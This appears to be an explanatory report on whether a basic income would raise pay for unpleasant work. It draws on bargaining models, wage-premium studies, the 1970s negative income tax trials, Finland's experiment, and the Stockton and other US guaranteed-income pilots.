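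Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, people without a job receive offers at random. Each match between a worker and a job has a productivity, θ, which is what it yields before the employer pays for wages or good conditions. The basic income is *b* and the wage is *w*. Job conditions have a value *a*, which can be negative in an unpleasant job and is zero for someone without a job. Good conditions cost the employer money, while bad ones save the employer money. A person's satisfaction, *u*, depends on their income and conditions.

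When a worker and an employer meet, they bargain over the wage and the conditions together. For people who think only about the present, they settle on the combination that makes this product as large as possible:

[u(w + b, a) − u(b, 0)]^α × [θ − w − a]^(1 − α)

The first bracket is what the worker gains by taking the job, and the second is the employer's profit. The worker's bargaining power, α, is between 0 and 1. If no combination leaves both better off, the worker turns the job down and keeps looking.

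If an extra euro is worth the same to rich and poor, *b* adds equally to both terms in the first bracket and cancels out. The wage, the conditions and the jobs people accept all stay the same, as in the €500 example.

But an extra euro usually matters more to people who have less, and people without a job have less. The payment helps them more than it would if they were working, so they gain less by taking a job, and the employer has to offer better terms. Bernhard and colleagues show this for a special case in which each extra euro matters less than the last but each improvement in conditions matters as much as the one before. A small basic income shifts some of the gain from employers to workers and makes people choosier, while a large one does the opposite.

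The table gives an example of that special case. The job yields €2,400 a month, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the worker's satisfaction is 80√y + *a*, where *y* is total income.

| Basic income | Wage | Value of job conditions | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €1,600 | −€1,200 | €2,000 |
| €400 | €1,200 | −€200 | €1,400 |
| €900 | €700 | €450 | €1,250 |
| €1,600 | €0 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
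| €2,500 | −€900 | €2,050 | €1,250 |

Up to an income of €1,600, this worker would rather have another euro than a euro's worth of better conditions. Above that, they would rather have the better conditions. The wage tops up the basic income to €1,600, so it falls by a euro for every euro of basic income. With a basic income of €400, the wage falls by €400, but the conditions improve by €1,000, so the employer's profit falls by €600. Someone who looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that the employer had captured the whole payment.

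The employer gains only when the basic income exceeds €1,600, and by then the worker is paying to have the job. This holds in every version of the special case, because the employer starts to gain exactly when the wage reaches zero. If wages can't fall below zero, raising the basic income further changes nothing. So the reversal is no reason to expect a large floor to help employers who still have to pay their staff.

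The special case is extreme, because people don't stop wanting more money once their income reaches a fixed level. If each improvement in conditions also mattered less than the last, workers would take some of their gain as income, and wages might fall by less or even rise. The model also holds the number of job offers fixed, which makes sense for a trial with 107 recipients in a country of over 80 million, but not for a national floor.

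In another version of the model, each job's conditions are fixed and nobody can bargain over them. Bernhard and colleagues prove (Proposition 3) that a larger basic income then leads people to refuse some unpleasant jobs they would have taken before and accept some pleasant ones they would have refused. Average pay in unpleasant work could rise without anyone getting a raise. If the employers with the least productive unpleasant jobs can't afford the pay people now want, those jobs go unfilled, and the average across the remaining jobs is higher.

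Defenders of a floor can therefore accept that people keep a basic income whether or not they work, and still expect it to strengthen workers' bargaining position. How much it does so is an empirical question. In the German trial that the model was built to interpret, recipients did not clearly move towards better conditions and lower pay.

### Wages when unemployment benefits change

Unemployment benefits should affect wages more than a basic income does. In the €500 example, each euro of benefit raised the wage by 50 cents, while the basic income did not change it. Green cites research by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller, which found that changes in unemployment benefits in Austria had no effect on wages. If wages don't respond to money that people lose when they start work, they seem unlikely to respond much to money that people keep.

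Supporters of a floor have a partial answer. Unemployment benefit comes with conditions and often runs out, so a worker's threat to live on it isn't very convincing. A permanent payment with no conditions would be a better fallback. The Austrian result also covers only wages, so people with higher benefits may have held out for safer or cleaner work.

Green contrasts it with research by Paul Beaudry and colleagues, who found that wages rise a good deal when changes in the mix of industries raise what workers could earn elsewhere. Green suggests that the prospect of a better job may help people bargain in a way that more income while out of work does not. If that is right, a floor would raise pay mainly by helping people find better jobs, and much less by making it easier to go without one.

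### Do bad jobs pay extra now?

If employers had to pay extra for danger and dirt, wage data should show it. Brown (1980), in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, reviewed roughly the first decade of attempts to find this extra pay and described the results as mixed. Lucas, for example, had found higher pay for repetitive work and bad conditions but lower pay for jobs that needed physical strength. The usual explanation for the failures was that, as Rosen noted, people who can command high pay give up some of it for better conditions, and that researchers couldn't observe ability well enough to adjust for this.

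Brown tested this explanation on 470 young American men surveyed seven times between 1966 and 1973. Most had changed occupation at least once, so Brown could compare the same man's pay in different jobs. This removes the effect of anything fixed about him, such as his intelligence or family background. Even so, the men earned significantly less in repetitive jobs, and there was no reliable premium for heat, cold, damp or hazards. Comparing different men had shown extra pay for a higher risk of death, but that premium was no longer statistically significant when Brown compared each man's own jobs.

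Brown considered five possible reasons and found none entirely convincing. Poor measurement of job conditions could hide a premium, but it couldn't easily make dull work look worse paid than interesting work. Imperfect competition didn't seem to be enough either. Brown argued that even if workers underestimated the differences between workplaces, they would still prefer the better ones, so unpleasant jobs should still pay equally capable people somewhat more.

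More recent research has found that better-paid jobs tend to have better benefits and conditions. Mas reports that in 2014, benefits such as health insurance made up more than twice as large a share of pay packages near the top of the US wage distribution as near the bottom. Mas also cites survey research by Nicole Maestas and colleagues, in which American workers with degrees earned about 68% more than those without. When the value of conditions such as flexible hours and working from home was added to pay, workers with degrees were about twice as well off, partly because they valued those conditions more.

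Kurt Lavetti and Ian Schmutte did the most careful study of dangerous work that Mas describes. They had a complete official record of deaths at work and could follow people from one employer to another. Their estimate of the extra pay for dangerous work depends heavily on what they hold constant.

| What the comparison holds constant | Pay where there is one more death a year per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
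| Nothing | 16% lower |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | 32% higher |
| The same, plus the individual worker | 4% higher |
| The worker, the employer and the match between them | 19% higher |

The drop to 4% is odd, because comparing each worker with themselves should have removed more of the effect of ability and raised the figure. Lavetti and Schmutte attribute it to a job ladder. Jobs on the bottom rungs are dangerous, unpleasant and badly paid, and people who climb get both safer work and higher pay, so their moves make safety look well paid. When they also allowed for differences between employers, the premium reappeared, but it is still fairly small for most work. One more death a year per 1,000 workers is a very large difference in risk, and at the estimated premium, one more death per 10,000 would add less than 2% to pay.

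Mas attributes the ladder to employers' power over wages. In a perfectly competitive market, every employer would have to offer a given worker pay and conditions of the same total value. In reality, finding a job takes time, and people put up with a poor one until they find something better. Productive firms can then offer both higher pay and better conditions than others, and many do. These differences between firms can hide how much pay workers would give up for better conditions. Mas and Amanda Pallais found that workers would on average give up 8% of their pay to work from home, yet jobs that allowed it paid about 10% more than similar ones.

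Unmeasured working conditions make it even harder to tell how unpleasant work affects pay. Occupational statistics group cashiers in convenience stores with those in expensive boutiques, though they face different risks. Employers also change several conditions at once, so a factory may become safer but have worse shifts, with no change in the wage.

If pay depends mainly on which employer someone works for, and only slightly on how unpleasant the work is, an income floor would have little effect on pay even if it made people mind unpleasant work more. This seems to be the best argument that pay would hardly move.

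Defenders can reply that the trade-off between pay and working conditions appears when the comparison is clean enough. Scott Stern studied new biology PhDs with several job offers at once and found that the jobs with more freedom to do science offered the same person less money. Germany's ban on smoking indoors provides evidence from work closer to the kind a floor is meant to improve. Mas describes a study by Daniel Wissmann, who followed people in bar and restaurant "mini-jobs", small part-time or temporary jobs with capped pay. Their daily earnings fell by 2.5% after the air got cleaner. Wages in these jobs are more flexible than most, and employers have little spare profit to share, so a premium for unpleasant conditions is easier to detect.

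Evidence from factories is less consistent. Of two studies of random safety inspections in the United States, one found that wages fell by 2 to 3% afterwards, and the other found no clear change in payroll. Mas adds that a fall could simply mean employers passed on some of the cost of the repairs to workers.

Widerquist could reply that we should expect no pay premium for unpleasant work where people can't refuse the worst jobs. That's a fair point, but it also means that wage data from a country without an income floor can't show that he is right.

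### Leaving without somewhere to go

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2022), in *Exit strategy or exit trap*, challenge Widerquist's "power to say no". They argue that this power helps people in insecure jobs only if employers believe the threat to leave, and that for most of these workers the threat isn't credible. A cleaner who quits one badly run hotel will probably be applying to others much like it. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere warn that disadvantaged workers who leave could end up in an "exit trap", in a worse position than before.

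The University of Bath blog post *The power to walk away* adds that the payments under serious discussion in Europe look too small for most people to quit without another job lined up. People who leave may also lose a pension or health cover, and those who have to move for work may lose free childcare from relatives and neighbours. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Green cites, argues that friendships at work and the need for a good reference also keep people in their jobs.

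Canada's recent history supports the idea that people need other jobs to go to. Green reports that the share of workers in precarious jobs, such as short-term contracts and part-time work, rose in the early 1990s recession and stayed high until 2019. The share fell during the pandemic to about its late-1980s level and has stayed there since. Green attributes the fall to a tight labour market, in which employers had to compete for staff. Mill similarly said that disliked work would pay well if workers were scarcer than jobs.

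Green also doubts that a floor would get employers to clean up dirty jobs. In the bargaining model he uses, an employer cleans up a job if doing so costs less than the extra pay workers want for putting up with the dirt. The size of the floor doesn't affect that decision. A more generous floor might close some of the least productive workplaces, but it would close clean ones as well as dirty ones, so the share of dirty jobs could rise or fall.

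Everyone in a workplace also shares its conditions. If one packer leaves because the warehouse is freezing, the employer hires another, and the warehouse is still freezing. Green thinks that people have to act together to change this, and that sending each of them money separately is a roundabout way to encourage it. Some might use the money to leave good jobs in the hope of finding better ones. He also objects on moral grounds that paying people for being humiliated at work may only deepen the insult. He cites the economist Walter Block, who argued that the law needn't forbid harassment at work because workers already receive extra pay for putting up with it. Most people would find that absurd, and Green takes this as a sign that work isn't an ordinary market exchange.

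Green prefers regulation, which makes bad jobs more expensive for employers without relying on anyone to quit. In one version of the model, an income floor does help. Employers there have to spend money on a decent workplace before they hire anyone, so they create too few good jobs, and a higher income out of work corrects this by letting people wait for one. Green thinks regulation would correct it more effectively. The blog Conversable Economist, which discusses his argument, remarks that some advocates of a basic income put a surprising amount of faith in the free market for labour.

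Defenders reply that most of the costs of leaving fall on people who already have a job. Someone who turns down a vacancy gives up no pension and no friends at work. Employers have to keep refilling dirty, dull jobs that people soon leave, so they have to worry about applicants even if nobody on the staff would dare to quit. Pay can also rise when only some applicants become choosier, because an employer has to offer enough to attract the last few it needs.

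Green's result on cleaning up also depends on assuming that workers want a fixed sum for putting up with dirt. If that sum rises with income, some employers will clean up their workplaces. Michael Veall also objected to Green that low-skilled workers probably have more of the dirty jobs. A floor would mostly affect the employers who hire them, so even if it closed the same proportion of their clean and dirty workplaces, dirty jobs would become a smaller share of all jobs. Green reports this objection but still believes that no employer would switch from dirty to clean.

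Wright argues that a floor would help workers act together by serving as a permanent strike fund. *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option* also cites Kathi Weeks in support of the idea that people walking away from bad work could force society to organise work differently. Neither argument answers Green's complaint that nothing in a basic income makes people act together, though doing so would be easier if they could afford to miss a few pay packets.

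Regulation has its own weakness because it usually depends on someone complaining. In the United States, any worker can report a safety hazard to the government, but Mas notes that unions have been better able to use this right. People who can afford to lose their job may also be more willing to complain, so a floor might help regulation work. Regulators can deal with fumes and unguarded machines more easily than with work that is merely tedious or looked down on. For those jobs, the only pressure on employers may come from people's reluctance to do them.

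## How much work people gave up in the negative income tax trials

Employers notice that people are reluctant to do a bad job only when too few apply. The first large trials of an income floor measured something close to that shortage, because governments wanted to know how much less recipients would work. The United States began four trials between 1968 and 1971, and the Canadian province of Manitoba followed in 1974. All of them tested a negative income tax. Munnell writes in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that many experts at the time saw it as a simple replacement for a welfare system that critics accused of discouraging work.

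| Trial | Years | Sample | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | about 1,300 families | Couples |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970–72 | about 800 families | Couples |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970–78 | about 4,800 families | Couples and single mothers |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | about 1,800 families | Black couples and single mothers |
| Winnipeg, Manitoba | 1974–78 | 821 couples, plus others | Couples, single mothers and single adults |

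Researchers in each place randomly assigned a sample of low-income families to receive payments or serve as a comparison group. According to *The negative income tax* (Moffitt, 1981), the average US plan had a taper of 50% and guaranteed about the poverty line, which was $6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977. A family of four on that plan would have received something until it earned about $12,400. Researchers varied the guarantee and the taper to see how people responded to each. The rural trial, for example, combined guarantees of 50, 75 or 100% of the poverty line with tapers of 30, 50 or 70%. Most families knew that the payments would last three years, though some in Seattle and Denver had five.

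### The old consensus

According to Moffitt, husbands in the four US trials worked 1% to 8% fewer hours than husbands in the comparison groups. The reduction for wives ranged from almost nothing to 55%, although Moffitt thought the highest figure might be due to chance. Single mothers worked 12% fewer hours in Seattle and Denver and 28% fewer in Gary than mothers who could claim ordinary welfare.

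Most husbands did not change their hours. Average hours fell mainly because a few husbands went without a job for a while, usually by taking longer to find the next one. Moffitt suggests that because most men's jobs had fixed hours, men who wanted to work less often had no choice but to stop working. Employers would therefore have lost a whole worker now and then, rather than an hour a week from everyone.

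Moffitt also separated the effects of the guarantee and the taper. Raising the guarantee by $20 a week, in 1977 dollars, reduced husbands' work by 0.4 hours a week, wives' by 0.8 and single mothers' by 1.8. Raising the taper by ten percentage points reduced husbands' work by 0.3 hours and wives' by 1.2, but single mothers worked half an hour more, presumably to make up the lost income. Because a larger guarantee reduced work even without a steeper taper, a universal basic income would probably reduce hours too.

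Researchers disagreed about how large these effects were, even when they used the same data. The official summary of the New Jersey trial, quoted in the Senate Finance Committee's *materials related to welfare research and experimentation* (1978), called the changes in work "generally quite small". Mathematica's *The New Jersey Graduated Work Incentive Experiment* lists "no widespread withdrawal from work" as its first key finding. But John Cogan of the Rand Corporation found a large, statistically significant withdrawal from work among white husbands in the same trial.

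People in the Winnipeg trial seemed to give up little work. *Basic Income in a Small Town*, by Calnitsky and Latner, reports the standard estimates, which Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson published in 1991. Men worked about 1% fewer hours, married women 3% fewer and unmarried women 4% fewer.

### The 2025 reassessment

Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reanalysed the results for couples in every trial except the rural one. They first ran balance tests, which check whether the payment and comparison groups were alike before the payments began. Differences between the groups should be small if families were assigned at random.

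The payment and comparison groups in the Seattle and Gary trials were not well matched. Before the payments started, men in Seattle's payment group earned $159 a month less than men in the comparison group, when average earnings were $392 a month. This was probably because aircraft building at Boeing collapsed, which pushed local unemployment to 14% in 1971. The whole comparison group had joined by December 1970, but half of the payment group joined between August and October 1971, when many more people were out of work. Layoffs at steel mills caused a similar problem in Gary. Riddell and Riddell therefore left both cities out of their main estimates.

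The remaining trials show much larger falls in work than the old consensus, especially among women.

| Change among couples offered payments | Women's hours | Women's employment | Men's hours | Men's employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −21% | −22% | −10% | −6% |
| Winnipeg | −26% | −17% | −8% | −5% |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −36% | −32% | −2% | 0% |

The figures for men in the last row are small enough that they could be due to chance. In Pennsylvania alone, men's hours fell by 9% and their employment by 6%, similar to the declines in Denver and Winnipeg.

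The 36% fall in wives' hours in New Jersey looks large because only about 15% of wives there had a job. It came to 86 hours a year for the average wife, compared with 101 in Denver and 144 in Winnipeg. Men in Denver worked 173 fewer hours a year, or about a month of full-time work.

Much of the revision comes from including families that the original analysis left out. The New Jersey team had analysed only 693 of the 1,357 families it enrolled, those who stayed married and answered most of the interviews. It also dropped the first and last six months of the trial, when families were getting used to the payments or preparing for them to end. Riddell and Riddell used all three years and kept couples who had separated or missed interviews.

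Winnipeg's records were in worse shape. The trial ended with no money for analysis, and much of the data stayed on paper in the Archives of Canada. Riddell and Riddell had it digitised, which raised the number of couples from 506 to 821. They could not reproduce Hum and Simpson's results, or even their sample. Hum and Simpson reported 348 couples in the comparison group, but the public data file contains only 181. The same file records zero hours of work for 195 couples who never enrolled. If Hum and Simpson counted those couples in the comparison group, the group would have seemed to work very little and the payments to have almost no effect. Riddell and Riddell cannot prove that this happened, but it would explain most of the discrepancy.

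The new estimates are more reliable for women than for men. The smaller public file for Winnipeg, which lacks the new records, gives nearly the same fall in women's hours. For men, it gives a smaller fall that could be due to chance. In New Jersey, men who later dropped out of the trial had worked fewer hours to begin with, which could bias the results for men. The state also started a generous welfare benefit for unemployed fathers in January 1969, so the comparison group had access to income support too. The official report had already given similar figures for Denver, but other researchers had usually combined that city's results with Seattle's.

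All these figures depend on what families told the researchers, and recipients had a reason to hide work. With a 50% taper, a family that concealed $100 of earnings kept an extra $50 of its payment. Moffitt reports that single mothers in Gary under-reported their income much more if they were receiving payments, and that their true fall in hours was probably about 9% rather than 28%. A later check in Seattle and Denver found a similar problem.

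The length of the trials probably biased the results in the other direction. Families in Seattle and Denver who expected five years of payments cut their work hours substantially more than those who expected three, so a permanent floor might have a larger effect. However, some evidence suggested that this difference was largely due to the high guarantees in those cities. Moffitt estimated that lowering the guarantee from 100% to 65% of the poverty line would reduce the fall in hours by about 2 percentage points for husbands and 6 for wives.

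### Pay and the jobs people moved to

Riddell and Riddell did not estimate the effect on hourly pay. Moffitt notes that people who spent longer between jobs might have used the time to find better-paid work, but the data from the trial period showed no rise in earnings. That is weak evidence on wages, because earnings also depend on hours worked and some recipients under-reported their earnings.

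*Job Change Behavior in the Rural Income Maintenance Experiment* (Miller, 1979) adds a little evidence on the kinds of jobs people left and took. It followed 241 men in Iowa and North Carolina who had jobs at the start and lived mainly on wages. Miller rated each job using outside surveys of people in the same occupation and industry, rather than the men's own opinions, because someone about to quit may be harsher about the work. The surveys covered pay, education, social status and satisfaction with the work.

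About 69% of the men left their employer within two years, and the payments had no clear overall effect on whether they left. But recipients in low-paid, low-status or unsatisfying jobs were more likely to leave than similar men without payments, while recipients in better jobs were less likely to. This is roughly what Widerquist's "power to say no" would predict. Among the men who left, recipients were unemployed for about three weeks longer over the two years than those without payments.

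Recipients did not use the extra time to find better jobs. Miller compared 133 men who had changed employers and were working two years later. Recipients had moved into jobs with lower status, in lines of work where people were less satisfied with what they did all day. The typical pay in the new jobs was not significantly different. Recipients who had started in the worst jobs moved down the most, while those who had started in good ones tended to move up. Miller suggests that the payments made it reasonable for men at the bottom to be less demanding about their next job.

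That gives some support to critics who expect an income floor to help employers fill bad jobs. However, Miller's ratings could not reflect danger, dirt or a long commute. A man who left a sawmill to become a janitor might lose status but still prefer the safer job.

The results on leaving are also fragile. Miller ran 51 tests for whether the payments affected some kinds of men or jobs differently, and six were significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about five, although five of Miller's six pointed in the same direction. A parallel study of New Jersey by Miller and Seymour Spilerman found some evidence of the opposite pattern, in which more generous payments were associated with less job-changing, particularly among men in the worse jobs.

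The finding that people worked less is clearer, but it doesn't necessarily mean they became choosier about jobs. Women in Winnipeg's payment group went to church more often and were more satisfied with their husbands' help at home. Riddell and Riddell suggest that families moved time from paid work to housework and social life.

### From hours to wages

The trials had too few recipients in any of these cities to affect local pay. About 540 couples in Winnipeg were in the payment group. Riddell and Riddell estimate that each couple worked about 267 fewer hours a year, which adds up to some 144,000 hours, or 72 full-time jobs, in a city of more than half a million people.

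Scattered recipients may also cut their work less than they would if everyone around them had the same payment. Calnitsky and Latner report that the Manitoba researchers worried about this, because recipients' friends would still be at work and their neighbours might disapprove. This was one reason the researchers also offered the floor to everyone in the town of Dauphin.

The trials can still give a rough idea of what a national floor might do to wages, because they measured how much less people work when pay stays the same. In the textbook model used earlier for the EITC, pay rises until the hours people offer match the hours employers want:

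rise in pay = fall in hours offered ÷ (employers' response + workers' response)

Suppose, as in that example, that employers want 0.3% less work for each 1% rise in pay, and that people offer 0.7% more. Together, these responses offset a 1% loss of hours, so pay rises by 1% for each 1% of hours withdrawn.

The average couple in Denver worked about 2,300 hours a year between them, and the payments reduced this by 274 hours, or 12%. If every worker in low-paid jobs responded the same way, pay would rise by about 12%. If recipients did only half of the work in these jobs, and nobody else changed their hours, pay would rise by about 6%.

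| Trial | Fall in couples' total hours | Rise in pay if recipients do half the work | Rise in pay if they do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Denver | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Winnipeg | 13% | 7% | 13% |

With Denver's figures, a job that paid $10 an hour would pay between $10.60 and $11.20. That is a noticeable raise, but its size depends heavily on how many other people would take the job for better pay. If nobody did, the raise would depend only on the employers' response of 0.3, and withdrawing 6% of hours would raise pay by 20%. If employers could easily replace workers with machines, the raise would be smaller.

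Women's hours may also fall less now than they did in the 1970s. Riddell and Riddell cite research showing that married women's decisions about work have become much less sensitive to pay and family income. They add that this may be less true of women who work few hours, who are among those most likely to qualify for a floor.

The calculation covers low-paid work in general. If recipients gave up pleasant and unpleasant work in equal proportion, pay for both would rise by the same percentage. With Denver's figures, and assuming recipients do half the work, pay would rise from $10 to $10.60 for an ordinary job and from $12 to $12.72 for a dirty one. The premium for dirty work would grow by only 12 cents.

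Suppose instead that dirty jobs made up a quarter of recipients' hours but half of the hours they gave up. Dirty work would then lose 12% of its hours and other work 4%. If the two were separate markets, the dirty job would pay $13.44 and the ordinary one $10.40, so the premium would rise from $2 to about $3. Some people would switch to dirty work for the extra pay, which would narrow the gap.

The trials' records offer little evidence on which of these cases is more realistic. Miller's findings on rural men come closest, and they fit the first case slightly better. Recipients were quicker to leave the worst jobs but tended to end up in other low-ranked ones, so employers with bad jobs may have lost few workers overall.

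## Finland, Stockton and the US city pilots

People who think an income floor would not discourage work often cite newer trials, in which recipients seem to have kept working or moved into better jobs. The best known were in Finland and in Stockton, California, and many American cities and counties have since run their own pilots. Researchers usually measured whether recipients had a job, less often how much they earned, and rarely how unpleasant the jobs were.

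### What Finland tested

In January 2017 the Finnish government began paying €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58. The Social Insurance Institution picked them at random from about 175,000 people on minimum unemployment benefits. Those picked were required by law to take part, and the rest of the 175,000 became the control group. Recipients no longer had to look for work, and they kept the full €560 if they found it.

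The Finnish payment replaced a benefit worth about the same after tax. As Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues point out in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, people who stayed out of work therefore got no extra money. Without it, they had little reason to become choosier about jobs.

The basic income increased how much recipients gained by taking a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, measured this with the participation tax rate, the share of a new wage that someone loses to tax and reduced benefits. For a full-time job at €2,000 a month, about the median pay for cleaning work, the average rate fell from 65.5% to 42.5%. Someone on the ordinary benefit gained €690 a month by taking the job, while a basic income recipient gained €1,150. By the same calculation, a recipient would gain about €690 from a job that paid only €1,200.

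Widerquist expects people to demand better pay because they can live without a job, but the Finnish payment gave people a reason to accept worse pay. Groot predicted this for a basic income that replaces benefits, and critics who fear a subsidy to employers would expect it too. The government hoped for this effect. Markus Kanerva, an official in the prime minister's office, told Finland Abroad, in *Finland's basic income may boost motivation to accept work*, that the payment should encourage unemployed people to take jobs "even if the pay is not high".

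The trial did give recipients something like Widerquist's "power to say no", because they could turn down a job or a training course and keep their €560. Few made much use of this. In the first year, about 65% of recipients agreed a job-search plan with the employment service, compared with 70% of the control group. One reason is that 42% of recipients had been getting a larger benefit because they had children, and they had to follow the old rules to claim the difference. Training and work programmes also paid a little extra. Officials sanctioned about 11% of recipients and 9% of the control group, mostly for refusing a programme. The difference is a small sign that recipients felt freer to refuse, but it concerns programmes rather than jobs.

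### What happened to work and earnings in Finland

Verho and colleagues used official records of jobs and earnings, so they did not have to rely on people answering a survey.

| | Control group | Difference for recipients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in work, 2017 | 49 | +1.5 | −2.3 to +5.4 |
| Days in work, 2018 | 77 | +6.6 | +1.3 to +11.9 |
| Earnings, 2017 | €4,251 | +€9 | −€276 to +€295 |
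| Earnings, 2018 | €6,715 | +€295 | −€117 to +€708 |

The first-year increase in work is small enough to be due to chance. The second-year increase is larger, but in January 2018 the government introduced the activation model, a reform that cut unemployment benefit by 4.65% for people who, over three months, had neither worked at least 18 hours nor spent five days in a programme. The reform affected the control group more than the recipients, who could lose only a top-up. In *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated* (2020), Hämäläinen and Verho say that nobody will ever know how much of the second-year result came from the reform. They estimate that the payment added between one and a half and six days of work a year.

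They also suggest that the reform may have made the control group look worse. Some people in that group took occasional jobs that paid too little per day to count as employment in the main measure. When Verho and colleagues counted every job with any earnings in the *Online Appendix for 'Removing Welfare Traps'* (2021), the second-year gap grew slightly, to 7.9 days, so the way they counted jobs does not seem to explain the gap.

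Salokangas and colleagues combined the two years and found that recipients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be employed. That figure includes the year of the reform, and the difference disappeared once the payments stopped.

None of these researchers reported hourly pay or job conditions, but the second-year figures allow a rough guess about pay. Recipients worked 8.6% more days than the control group and earned 4.4% more. If both figures are right, the extra days paid about €45 each, compared with about €87 for an average day's work in the control group. We would expect this if the payment led people to take low-paid jobs they would otherwise have turned down. But the earnings estimate is very uncertain, and at the top of its range the extra days would have paid more than the average.

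Even if recipients accepted lower pay, they worked too few extra days to lower wages much. If all 175,000 people in the target group had responded the same way, they would have filled about 700 to 3,200 more year-round jobs, in a country where about 2.5 million people work. Verho and colleagues think many of them lacked the skills or health to find work easily. A third had only basic education, and the payment was worth most in jobs that paid at least €1,700 a month, which may have been out of reach for many.

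There is a little evidence about the kind of work recipients did. In *Basic income and employment*, Ylikännö and Kangas report a survey at the end of the trial in which recipients were more likely than the control group to say they had been able to do meaningful work. The survey found 35% of recipients and 28% of the control group in work, while the official records showed 27% and 25%. People with jobs, especially recipients, were therefore probably more likely to respond. About a third of those in work worked part-time, and two-thirds of the part-timers wanted full-time hours.

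Researchers also interviewed 81 recipients in depth. According to the University of Helsinki's *Universal basic income experiment in Finland*, some felt freer to care for relatives or neighbours, and many who did such unpaid activities called them work. This fits van der Veen and Van Parijs's 1986 prediction that people with an income floor will do work they value for little or no pay.

### Stockton

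In February 2019 the mayor of Stockton, Michael Tubbs, launched the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED), a trial that gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years. *Preliminary Analysis*, by West, Castro Baker and colleagues, describes it as the first mayor-led guaranteed income trial in the United States. The organisers chose addresses at random, then randomly assigned people to the payment or to a control group of about 200.

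According to SEED's *Employment* page, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, while in the control group it rose from 32% to 37%. According to a University of Pennsylvania announcement, recipients found full-time work at more than twice the rate of other people. This compares a rise of 12 points with a rise of 5.

In a group of 125, a rise of 12 percentage points is 15 people. If recipients had gained only as much as the control group, it would have been six, so the claim depends on about nine people. Recipients had started lower, so the two groups were only three points apart at the end of the year. With groups this small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of five or six points. The result is encouraging but is weak evidence that the payments helped anyone find a job.

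Stockton's first-year results end in February 2020, just before the pandemic closed much of the economy, so the whole second year was unusual. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) lists a 7-point rise in employment for Stockton, where payments ended in January 2021. That figure equals the first-year difference in full-time work, so it may not include the pandemic year, and it would be risky to treat it as evidence that the gains lasted.

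SEED says the payments gave recipients the emotional and financial capacity to take risks. That could well help someone leave a bad job, for instance by letting them give up a shift to go to an interview. But $500 a month is too little to live on, so most people would still need another job to go to. One recipient SEED quotes used the money differently and said it was "like getting paid to be a homemaker".

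SEED's employment figures count full-time jobs but do not show whether the new jobs were safer, cleaner or better paid per hour than the old ones.

### Thirty pilots together

Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. They found 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Of these, 35 had randomly assigned groups and published results for individuals, and 30 of the 35 reported employment. The average payment in those 30 was about $600 a month, or roughly 40% of recipients' household income. Payments lasted 19 months on average, and recipients kept them regardless of their earnings.

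The results ranged from a 19-point fall in employment to a 20-point rise. Their average depends on how much weight the small pilots get.

| Pilots included | Average change in the share of people employed |
|---|---|
| All 30, counted equally | +0.8 points |
| The 26 smaller pilots, counted equally | +1.4 points |
| The 4 largest pilots, counted equally | −3.2 points |
| All 30, weighted by number of recipients | −0.4 points |

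Corinth and Mayhew give the averages for all 30 pilots and for the four largest. The other two averages can be calculated from their list of results. The four largest pilots had 55% of all recipients. Employment fell by 4 to 5 percentage points in Los Angeles, in Compton and in the OpenResearch study in Illinois and Texas, and it hardly changed in Chelsea, Massachusetts.

Half of the 30 pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and the typical pilot lost track of about a third of its participants. With so few people left, chance alone would typically move a pilot's result by about seven points in either direction. The actual results vary only slightly more than that, so chance could explain both a 10-point rise in one small city and a 10-point fall in another.

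Attrition, the loss of participants who stop answering surveys, can also make payments appear to have an effect when they had none. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients and 100 people in the control group, and half of each group has a job. If 40 of the 50 working recipients answer the final survey but only 30 of the 50 without work do, 57% of the recipients who answer will be employed. If 30 people with jobs and 30 without answer in the control group, the figure there will be 50%. The payments will seem to have raised employment by seven percentage points, though they had no effect on it.

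Average attrition was 37% in the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it. The Los Angeles pilot, by far the largest, lost 55% of its original sample, while OpenResearch lost almost nobody. Both found falls of about 4 points, which is reassuring, but two pilots can't show how much attrition affected results in the rest. Corinth and Mayhew don't compare results by attrition.

*Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) uses only four studies, chosen partly because their recipient and control groups lost similar shares of participants. They are Compton, Chelsea, OpenResearch and Baby's First Years, a trial for new mothers. Payments reduced employment by about 1.3 percentage points and working time by about half an hour a week, which Landry considers too small to matter much. Landry found no evidence that wages rose in any of the four. The Jain Family Institute, which published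 the review, supports guaranteed income and evaluated one of the pilots, so it had no obvious reason to play down a rise in pay.

All 30 pilots overlapped with the pandemic or the recovery from it. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear pattern by date, but the government was also sending money to people in the control groups for part of this time, which may have changed the effect of the pilots' payments.

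### Claims of higher pay and better benefits

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) is much more favourable. It concludes from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment and that recipients find better-paid jobs with better benefits. The organisation campaigns for cash payments and gave $1 million towards the Stockton pilot's $3 million budget. The memo ends by calling on governments to replace work requirements with cash.

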